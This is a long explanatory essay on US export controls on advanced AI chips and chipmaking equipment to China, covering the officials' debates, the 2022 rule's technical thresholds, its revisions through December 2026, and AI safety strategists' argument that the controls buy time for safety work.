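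Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, also favored continued sales, according to Carnegie, because they wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. They expected a ban on the best chips to encourage Beijing to build up its own industry, which might leave the United States facing a China that was nearly as capable and no longer needed American suppliers. They also thought China's dependence would give Washington leverage in talks about AI. On these points the Treasury was closer to Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper than Khan's own office was, although Treasury officials were more doubtful that the United States could slow China at all.

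The US Trade Representative and the Commerce Department leaned towards the Treasury, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared much of its view. Her position mattered because her department included BIS, which would have to write and enforce the rule. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy sided with the NSC. Everyone agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far they should go.

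NSC officials replied that China was already trying to replace American technology, so continued sales would not keep it dependent. Chhabra was still making this case in September 2025, when he recorded ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, had already taught Beijing that relying on the United States was risky. He described a pattern across industries in which China buys a product until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier. This argument works well against the claim that sales would stop Chinese firms from developing their own chips, but less well against the claim that sales would slow them down, because a Chinese chipmaker gains customers when the better foreign product disappears.

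Carnegie also describes heavy lobbying from industry, with one NSC official accusing companies such as Nvidia of a "scorched-earth campaign". It is hard to tell how much of this came before October 2022, because The Wire China reports that the controls caught Nvidia off guard. Carnegie's statement that equipment makers were more supportive because they had less business in China is doubtful, since CSET had found in 2022 that China had become their largest market. After the rule came out, the equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known Washington lobbyist and complained that the restrictions stopped them from competing with foreign rivals.

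Biden sided with the NSC. Former officials recalled that he asked for narrow controls and told them to "use a scalpel", but was more aggressive about technological competition in general. He had approved the policy by early 2022, according to The Wire China. The plan also influenced the US response to Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, national security adviser Jake Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia as soon as the full-scale invasion began in February 2022.

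The rule for China took until October. Carnegie attributes the delay to lobbying and the disputes between departments, and says these also led officials to begin cautiously and plan regular updates. Biden's approval early in the year therefore seems to have settled that there would be controls, while officials kept arguing about how far they should go. They held much of this debate in secret so that China would not learn how large the measures were.

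### August to October 2022

In the summer of 2022 Nvidia was preparing for full production of its H100, which was set to be the most powerful AI chip on the market. Officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises, but that China's reaction made it easier to go ahead and made the need to act quickly clearer.

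On 26 August the government told Nvidia in a private letter that the company now needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China or Russia. The letter stopped these sales about six weeks before the public rule. Nvidia then disclosed the restriction in a filing to investors, which was the first public sign of the policy.

Sullivan gave the reasoning in a speech on 16 September. He said the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. It must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies including advanced logic and memory chips. He meant a lead in the technology itself, such as chips and chipmaking, and he expected American strength in AI to follow from it.

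The new standard went beyond the National Security Commission's proposal to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also had no obvious limit, because any sale that helps China narrows the lead a little. Chhabra defended the standard to ChinaTalk as a return to older practice. He said that during the Cold War, Western governments did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. That idea became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival planning to fight it.

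American officials had spent months asking Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own equipment makers. Both were reluctant, and the White House decided to go first. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called the American controls a "down payment" that would show the allies that Washington was willing to bear costs. The CSET papers had warned against this gamble. If Tokyo Electron and ASML could go on selling to China, American companies would lose customers and Chinese fabs would lose much less.

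The gamble partly worked. Talks moved faster after October, and in January 2023 Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the US government's guest house. He gave them three arrows stitched together on white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both countries had agreed to impose controls too, though theirs remained looser than the American ones. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that the Japanese government had tolerated lost profits because it could not accept a conflict with the United States.

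Buchanan later said he would have preferred to go further on this point. The United States could have applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, as it did to chips, and banned foreign sales without waiting for the allies' agreement. He described his view as "always maximalist", and said people in Sullivan's position had to balance concerns that he did not.

### What the officials had in mind

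BIS justified the rule by citing weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Allen questioned whether that was the full explanation when he interviewed Buchanan for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He pointed out that an agency has to give reasons that fit its legal powers but doesn't have to give every reason its officials had. He asked whether Buchanan had also been thinking in 2022 about upcoming large general-purpose models.

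Buchanan replied that he had believed since before he joined the government that AI was important for national security and that computing power was important for AI. He refused to speak for his colleagues. He said nobody could dispute that China used American chips in military systems, and "that's kind of all you need".

Chhabra was more open with ChinaTalk nine months later, saying the development of language models had been "a big focus" when the chip controls went into place. The argument people found easiest to understand was that the same chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions or design weapons. He said this was true, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that such work used at most about 2% of the chips.

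Chhabra's statement is the best evidence that the public case for the controls was narrower than the private one. Weapons designers need far fewer chips than a company that trains large AI models, and a government can set aside a small supply for them, so a ban on sales to the whole country is an inefficient way to stop them. Such a ban makes much more sense as a way to slow the training of large models. Chhabra argued that the military reason still applied, because Chinese technology companies cannot refuse to help the armed forces or intelligence services and will supply them with whatever AI they build.

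It is harder to establish what officials expected those models to do. Carnegie writes that, according to Biden officials, the restrictions were essential for winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the footnote for that sentence cites a White House summary of Biden's November 2022 meeting with Xi Jinping, not an interview, and its link goes to a consulting firm's page explaining what AGI is. In passages of the study supported by interviews, officials speak of a first mover's economic and military advantages and of the Pentagon's fear that Chinese forces were catching up.

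Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", since nuclear weapons and code-breaking were reason enough. His more specific concern was cyber operations, which he had studied before he turned to AI. By 2021 he thought it reasonable to infer that AI would affect them. Chhabra also emphasised cyberattacks, estimating that a model could repeat the break-in at Equifax, an American credit agency, for less than fifty cents. But he was describing the models of 2025, so the example better explains why he still supports controls than why he wanted them in 2022.

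These interviews all took place after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made language models famous, so anyone who had worked on the controls had a reason to remember having predicted their rise. Buchanan's 2020 article is good evidence that he did. Chhabra had also become head of national security policy at Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls. That gave him an interest in describing the controls as AI policy, although his admission about the weapons argument does not make the administration he served in look good. When explaining the 2022 decision, neither man mentioned the danger that AI might escape its makers' control.

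### The claim that longtermists drove the policy

Long before most of these interviews, the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), which argued that longtermists were "key players" in Biden's decision. Other commentators had attributed the decision to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral priorities, and many of its supporters work on preventing human extinction. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), by the same writer and also in Jacobin, went further and claimed that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

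The magazine identified the right people using only public documents. Former CSET staff held posts where they could shape the policy, they had published arguments for restricting China's chip industry, and a foundation close to effective altruism had funded the centre where they worked. The Wire China and Carnegie later confirmed, with accounts from inside the government, that these people had played a central part. Buchanan also traces the process to "a small group of us" who arrived in 2021, in which he includes Chhabra, McGuire, Khan and Teddy Collins.

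The claim that CSET directed the controls is much weaker. CSET had advised the government to keep allowing chip sales to civilian buyers in China, but the government stopped them. In a 2022 brief, published while the government was preparing the rule, CSET recommended a new agreement among the supplier countries instead of the unilateral controls that the United States went on to impose. If CSET had been directing the policy, it is unlikely to have published advice against one of the policy's main features. CSET's former employees were making decisions for a different employer, with information and pressures they had not had at Georgetown.

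The label "longtermist" is also doubtful for most of them. The evidence is strongest for Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jacobin quoted him as saying that it was hard to think of a topic more important than human survival. Buchanan recalls that once the group had found the chip chokepoint, Matheny asked how many other opportunities like it existed, which is the kind of question effective altruists like to ask. For Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan, the main link is that they worked at CSET. Chhabra had been a speechwriter, Buchanan had studied cyber operations, and McGuire had worked at the State Department. People with such careers have plenty of reasons to worry about Chinese military power that don't depend on a theory about the far future.

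The people who made the final decisions had no evident connection to the AI safety community. Sullivan backed the plan, the heads of the departments approved the strategy, and Biden settled the dispute. The first Trump administration had already extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made chips for Huawei, put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machines from China. Members of both parties in Congress welcomed the October rule, and Republicans asked for more. Their approval shows that the policy suited the politics of the time, but it came after the rule was issued, so it doesn't show who thought of the policy.

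These facts make it likely that any administration would have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking in those years. They explain much less about the ban on AI chips. The Trump measures targeted named companies, and no earlier rule had denied China a whole class of chips because of what they could do for AI. The Treasury opposed going so far, and the commerce secretary had doubts. According to Buchanan, few people cared about AI while the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He is praising his own foresight, but the resistance that Carnegie describes supports his account. Without this small group, the United States would probably have restricted AI chips later or less severely.

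Their influence is little evidence of their intentions, because someone who feared that a race would lead to unsafe AI could have supported the same controls as someone who simply wanted the American armed forces to stay ahead. Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET don't show which motive they had either, because the foundation had warned against pursuing technological superiority for its own sake. The strategy paper of summer 2021 would be better evidence than any of the interviews, since officials wrote it for each other more than a year before ChatGPT. However, Carnegie doesn't quote the paper, and its only cited source for it is an interview with a former White House official.

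## What did the October 2022 rule restrict, and how has it changed?

The October 2022 rule restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips, the tools for designing them, the machines that make them, and the parts for those machines. CSIS explained that these four restrictions depended on each other, since a Chinese company that could no longer buy American chips would otherwise design and make its own. BIS also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and stopped Americans from helping China's most advanced fabs. The restrictions took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October, beginning with chipmaking equipment.

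BIS has revised the controls repeatedly since October 2022. Until January 2025, it mostly closed gaps. The Trump administration later loosened the limits on chips sold to China and tightened those on chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

### Chips and the software to design them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also reached 4,800 on a measure that BIS later named total processing performance. This measure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS used the highest speed the maker claimed in a manual or brochure.

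Together the tests picked out chips for data centres, where thousands of processors work on one AI model and constantly exchange results. Fast chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles, were not restricted. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications to supply restricted chips to any buyer in China, which CSIS noted included American companies with data centres there. The foreign direct product rule extended the same limits to chips made abroad.

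The rule did less to stop ordinary Chinese designers from buying American design software. It required a licence for software specially designed to develop or produce the restricted chips, but otherwise it limited designers by restricting which fabs could make their chips. A Chinese company that used American software to design a chip above the limits now needed a US licence to send the design out of China for manufacture. A Taiwanese fab that knowingly made the chip without that licence would break US law. CSIS pointed out that this restriction worked even if the designer had pirated the software. Foreign fabs used American machines, which brought the finished chips under US jurisdiction anyway. The designer could still use a less advanced Chinese fab.

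BIS placed stricter limits on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, the National University of Defense Technology and seven national supercomputing centres. It extended the foreign direct product rule to them, which according to CSIS meant they could no longer have any chips made abroad. CSIS was surprised that the 28 did not include Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips. BIS added Cambricon to the Entity List in December 2022.

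### Machines and their parts

BIS controlled chipmaking equipment through a short list of machines and a broad restriction on certain fabs. The list had eleven entries, all for deposition tools, which lay thin films of material such as cobalt or tungsten on a wafer. Exporting these tools to anywhere in China required a licence.

The restriction on fabs covered every item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab that made any of the following:

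- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat;
- NAND chips, which keep data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory;
- DRAM chips, which hold the data a computer is working on, at 18 nanometres or below.

Because the restriction applied to the whole fab, it covered spare parts and old machines as well as new ones. CSIS concluded that the United States was trying to shut down SMIC's 14-nanometre production line rather than only slow its progress. A Chinese fab that made only older chips could still buy most American equipment. Fabs in China with owners from the United States or a list of friendly countries got a case-by-case review. This was a compromise on whether to exempt foreign-owned fabs, a question Khan and Flynn had found difficult.

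BIS also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that the seller knew would go into developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China. CSIS described this as a restriction on items from the Commerce Control List, but the text is not limited to that list. It even covers parts for quite primitive machines, because one of the categories it names includes any lithography machine that prints patterns smaller than 2.5 micrometres, a size that leading chipmakers reached more than forty years ago. A Chinese fab could therefore buy a complete machine for making old chips from an American company, while a Chinese toolmaker could not buy American parts to build a similar one. This part of the rule most closely follows the CSET researchers' idea of keeping China dependent on foreign machines.

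### Supercomputers and help from Americans

BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops or more in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, so 5,000 chips that each perform 20 trillion 64-bit calculations per second would reach the limit. The volume is roughly that of a room with 6,400 square feet of floor and racks six and a half feet high. An equally powerful system that took up more space would fall outside the definition.

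A seller who knew that a chip was for a supercomputer in China needed a licence even if the chip was far below the 4,800 limit. Without this requirement, a buyer could have built the supercomputer from a larger number of permitted chips. But the requirement depended on what sellers knew about their customers, and BIS expected it to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the restrictions on chips and the computers containing them.

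From 12 October, "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service equipment for the advanced fabs, even if the equipment had no American content and was outside US jurisdiction. For instance, an American engineer could not repair a Japanese machine at such a fab without a licence.

BIS based this ban on its power to stop Americans from supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction. That power usually applies only when people know they are contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that China had deliberately blurred the line between civilian and military industry, so an American could not tell where an advanced chip would end up. It therefore gave notice that helping any of these fabs could amount to supporting such weapons, even though the fabs mostly make chips for phones and computers.

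### How the rule differed from the research

The rule was narrower than Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan on chipmaking equipment and much broader on chips.

| | Khan and Flynn's plan | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Refuse lithography machines for chips at 45 nanometres or below, and other tools that the three supplier countries dominate | Restrict eleven kinds of deposition tool for all of China, and all supplies for fabs above the limits |
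| Finished chips | Keep selling, but refuse military users and uses | Refuse data-centre chips above the limits to every buyer |
| Allied coordination | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands act together | The United States acts first, and the other two agree to follow in January 2023 |
| Permitted civilian trade | All chips for peaceful commercial use | Only chips below the limits |

The October 2022 rule set its threshold at 16 nanometres rather than 45, which left a large part of China's chip industry free to grow. A fab making 28-nanometre chips could keep buying machines, so Khan and Flynn's figure of 0.2% for China's share of transistors does not apply to the rule. BIS also left lithography machines off its new list. These machines were central to Khan and Flynn's plan and came mostly from the Netherlands or Japan.

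The rule cut off sales to China of finished chips that Khan and Flynn had wanted the US to keep selling, and BIS did not wait for the equipment controls to work before doing so. CSIS defended the combination. It accepted that a ban on chip sales alone would have led China to replace imports with domestic chips, but argued that the other restrictions would prevent this by leaving Chinese designers without a good fab. The argument is sound, but it depends on the equipment restrictions being effective. CSIS acknowledged that Chinese fabs had expected such restrictions and had been buying machines far faster than they needed them.

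CSIS also cited the 2015 ban on Intel's Xeon processors to argue that officials could not keep chips sold to civilian buyers away from the military. The National University of Defense Technology, one of the ban's targets, kept obtaining the processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. Flynn and Matheny had cited the same ban, in the TaihuLight case, as evidence of import substitution. Both can be true, since different institutions built the machines, and a ban on selected buyers may be easy to evade and still encourage local production. This weakens the case for selective sales, but it doesn't show that a general ban would avoid either problem.

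### The A100, the A800 and the H20

Nvidia's A100 exceeded the 2022 processing limit by 4% and met the connection limit exactly. According to Nvidia's data sheet, it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a processing score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at up to 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the company had reduced the chip's connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and left the other main specifications almost unchanged. The A800 still scored 4,992, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both tests. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* quoted Nvidia's assurance that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. The assurance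 mattered because the rule also covered slower chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* explained that the change was largely aimed at the A800 and the newer H800. Licence applications to export a data-centre chip to China now faced a presumption of denial if the chip's total processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

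The density test keeps a company from evading the rule by dividing a restricted chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the A800 in half, each half would score 2,496, well under 4,800, and a customer could buy twice as many. But each half would also have half the area, so its density would be the same as the whole chip's. FPSBench's *NVIDIA A800 SXM4 80 GB* lists the A800's area as 826 square millimetres, which makes its density 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Both the whole chip and the halves would be above 5.92.

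The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also created a lower tier for data-centre chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the tier's limits as a score of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Sellers could notify BIS of a planned sale and wait 25 days to learn whether they could go ahead without a licence, so Chiao overstates the restriction by describing these chips as prohibited in China. The same procedure applied to powerful consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers.

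Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below this lower tier. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. Its density also had to be below 3.2, which at that score required an area of more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the die of its H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, and disabled much of its computing power, giving the H20 a density of about 2.9.

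| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

The H20 has less than half the A800's processing power, but it has 96 gigabytes of fast memory and more than twice the A800's connection speed, which BIS no longer tested. A chip running a finished model for users often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so the H20 was better suited to this work than its score suggests. Each version of the rule was based on some of the features that make a chip useful for AI, and Nvidia could reduce those features and keep the rest.

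### From new countries to the whole world

The October 2022 chip limits applied to goods going to China, so a Chinese company could still buy chips for a subsidiary elsewhere. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips were going. It also required licences for many more destinations (43, according to CSIS), including countries such as Kyrgyzstan where chip imports had risen suspiciously. BIS expected to approve applications for most of these destinations, since it mainly wanted to see who was buying.

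A companion rule extended the controls to several dozen more kinds of chipmaking equipment, mostly for logic chips below 16 nanometres. CSIS explained that the additions were meant to match the new Japanese and Dutch controls, although the American limits on some lithography machines were stricter than the Dutch ones. BIS also relaxed the ban on Americans providing help when they worked for companies in allied countries.

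In the 2023 rule, BIS responded to companies' complaints about the lack of warning in 2022 by saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on equipment. BIS also made AI more prominent in its reasons for the controls. In 2022 it had listed AI among the uses of advanced chips, but in 2023 it argued that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of advanced weapons. This was closer to the concern about large models that Buchanan and Chhabra later described.

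In October 2024, BIS made it easier for foreign data centres to get advanced chips. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an approved operator could receive them without a separate licence for each shipment, provided its government gave assurances about security.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips, along with 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to some equipment made abroad, as Buchanan had wanted in 2022, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important suppliers. On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

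In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Framework. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reported that the framework required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. For the first time, BIS also restricted the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

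A separate rule that month required fabs to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless there was evidence to the contrary. This made it harder for a Chinese company to have a chip made abroad under another designer's name.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Framework. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. But the framework remained in the regulations for another year and a half. Because it also repeated some older BIS guidance, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

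### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

The Trump administration was at first stricter about sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 and other chips matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth needed a licence. As in August 2022, the government did this by letter and left the published limits unchanged. The new requirement restored the kind of bandwidth test that BIS had dropped in 2023. Nvidia expected losses of up to $5.5 billion.

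The administration reversed the decision in July. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also departed from the approach of earlier administrations, which had treated a licence as a judgement about security rather than something to charge for.

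In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is roughly 15,800, more than three times the original limit and nearly seven times the H20's.

BIS put the new policy into law in January 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters still need a licence, but officials review each application individually instead of presuming denial. The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter has to show that:

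- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and production for China will not take fab capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers;
- the buyer will check its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

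Under the quantity limit, China can receive at most a third of the combined American and Chinese total of any given chip. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on the way to China, which also let the government collect its share through a 25% import tariff. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

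This is closer to what Khan and Flynn proposed, since civilian buyers in China can again apply for powerful chips, but it lacks the strict equipment controls they wanted first.

Members of Congress from both parties tried to limit the president's control over some of these decisions. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling restricted chips to China. The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill, but the final version left it out. The January 2026 rule's condition about American supply is a milder version of this requirement. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved that month, would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can block arms sales. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are.

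### Overseas data centres

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also use American chips that they could not import by renting them in foreign data centres. CSIS listed this as an unsolved problem in 2023. Export law applies to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands, but a customer who rents a computer over the internet receives only the results. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS clear authority over such rentals.

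The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the problem in a new rule, which it filed for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) had written the rule. Four years earlier, under a different president, the Treasury had opposed the NSC's plan to cut off chips.

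The rule restricts rented computing power by controlling the chips used to provide it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000, which equals about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. Clusters for training the largest models have tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold covers large-scale training while exempting smaller customers.

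Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The requirement also applies if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators that were renting chips to Chinese companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

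BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it saw a risk that buyers there would pass them on to China. Qualifying users with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt, though exporters must report the sales. BIS made it harder for some designers to rebut the presumption applied by fabs to advanced chips. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including the restriction on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

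### The law in December 2026

The changes Morrison Foerster lists do not affect the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips or the restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips up to the H200's class, exported from the United States to users in China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| More powerful AI chips for China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
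| Restricted chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Chips for data centres that rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies | Licence |
| Restricted chips for the five added countries | Licence, except for qualifying American-owned users |
| Supplies for advanced Chinese-owned fabs, and parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
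| Weights of closed AI models | No special licence requirement |

A Chinese company may now find it easier to get permission to install H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. The January policy allows case-by-case review for exports to China, while a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. This difference is hard to reconcile with a policy of limiting China's total compute. It makes more sense if the administration wants chips sold to China only on terms it has approved, with a share for the government.

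The November rule is also likely to change again. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of counting linked data centres to be key issues. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged, so operators that served Chinese customers before the rule do not yet know whether BIS will treat those deals as violations.

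## Why did some AI safety strategists welcome the controls?

Some AI safety strategists welcomed the controls because slowing China's AI development might give American developers time to make their systems safe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument to ChinaTalk in February 2025. He said that American developers with a two-year lead might spend six months of it making sure their systems were safe and still be ahead.

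Supporters had doubts from the start. Soon after the rule came out, one effective altruist guessed that it would slow Chinese AI by a few years, which seemed good for safety. They also expected the United States to lose influence, since it could no longer use chips to press China to adopt safety standards. They could not say which effect was larger. Amodei said his own plan "may be futile".

### The lead argument

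The argument has four steps: export controls slow Chinese developers; the American lead in models therefore grows; American developers can then pause, or put more of their effort into safety, without China overtaking them; and American developers do so.

Amodei thought that without a lead, neither the US nor China would have much reason to slow down. Opponents of AI safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down, and he told ChinaTalk that this was "absolutely correct". A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred to get more of the lead from export controls.

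As an example with invented numbers, suppose American models are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and American developers spend half of that lead, six months, on safety. If export controls raise the lead to 18 months and developers still spend half, they spend nine months on safety, three more than before. The result depends heavily on how developers decide how much of their lead to spend.

| How developers use their lead in models | Time for safety with a 12-month lead | Time for safety with an 18-month lead | Gain from the controls |
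|---|---|---|---|
| Spend half | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Spend a quarter, as Amodei suggested | 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Keep six months in reserve and spend the rest | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Spend two months whatever the lead | 2 months | 2 months | None |

If developers would spend two months on safety in any case, the controls add no time for it, however badly they hurt China. The controls also add none if China responds by speeding up enough to recover the six months.

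### What has to be true

The controls can slow China's best developers only if the most advanced models need more chips than smugglers can supply. Amodei defended this assumption in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model with results similar to OpenAI's o1, and some people took this as a sign that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought some were probably smuggled, while others had arrived before they were banned or were still legal to sell. He did not believe the controls were designed to stop purchases of that size. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most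 likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

He also denied that cheaper training would make chips matter less, because developers spend whatever they save on training better models. This is a good reason to expect the country with more chips to have the best model, but a weaker reason to expect it to reach any given level of dangerous capability long before others, since cheaper training also helps developers with few chips reach that level.

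The lead also has to last until advanced AI arrives. Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he told ChinaTalk that this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The effective altruist who worried about lost influence in 2022 pointed out that someone who expects advanced AI much later should value the controls less.

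A lead can also come too early to help safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them for safety to learning human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. If he is right, the October 2022 rule gave safety researchers little useful time at first, and its value to safety depended on whether the lead lasted several years.

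A compute lead from the chip controls can keep American models ahead only if American companies also guard those models. A rival that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

Export controls do nothing about the race among American companies. If one of them stops for six months, another may pass it long before a Chinese company does. Amodei's answer was that a single law can bind all the Western companies, whereas no authority governs both the United States and China. A safety law would slow every American developer at once, and the lead over China would determine how long they could wait before Chinese companies caught up. The lead argument is therefore a case for both chip controls and domestic regulation, but Washington can adopt the first without the second. In July 2026,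 *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, described each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories thought the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together.

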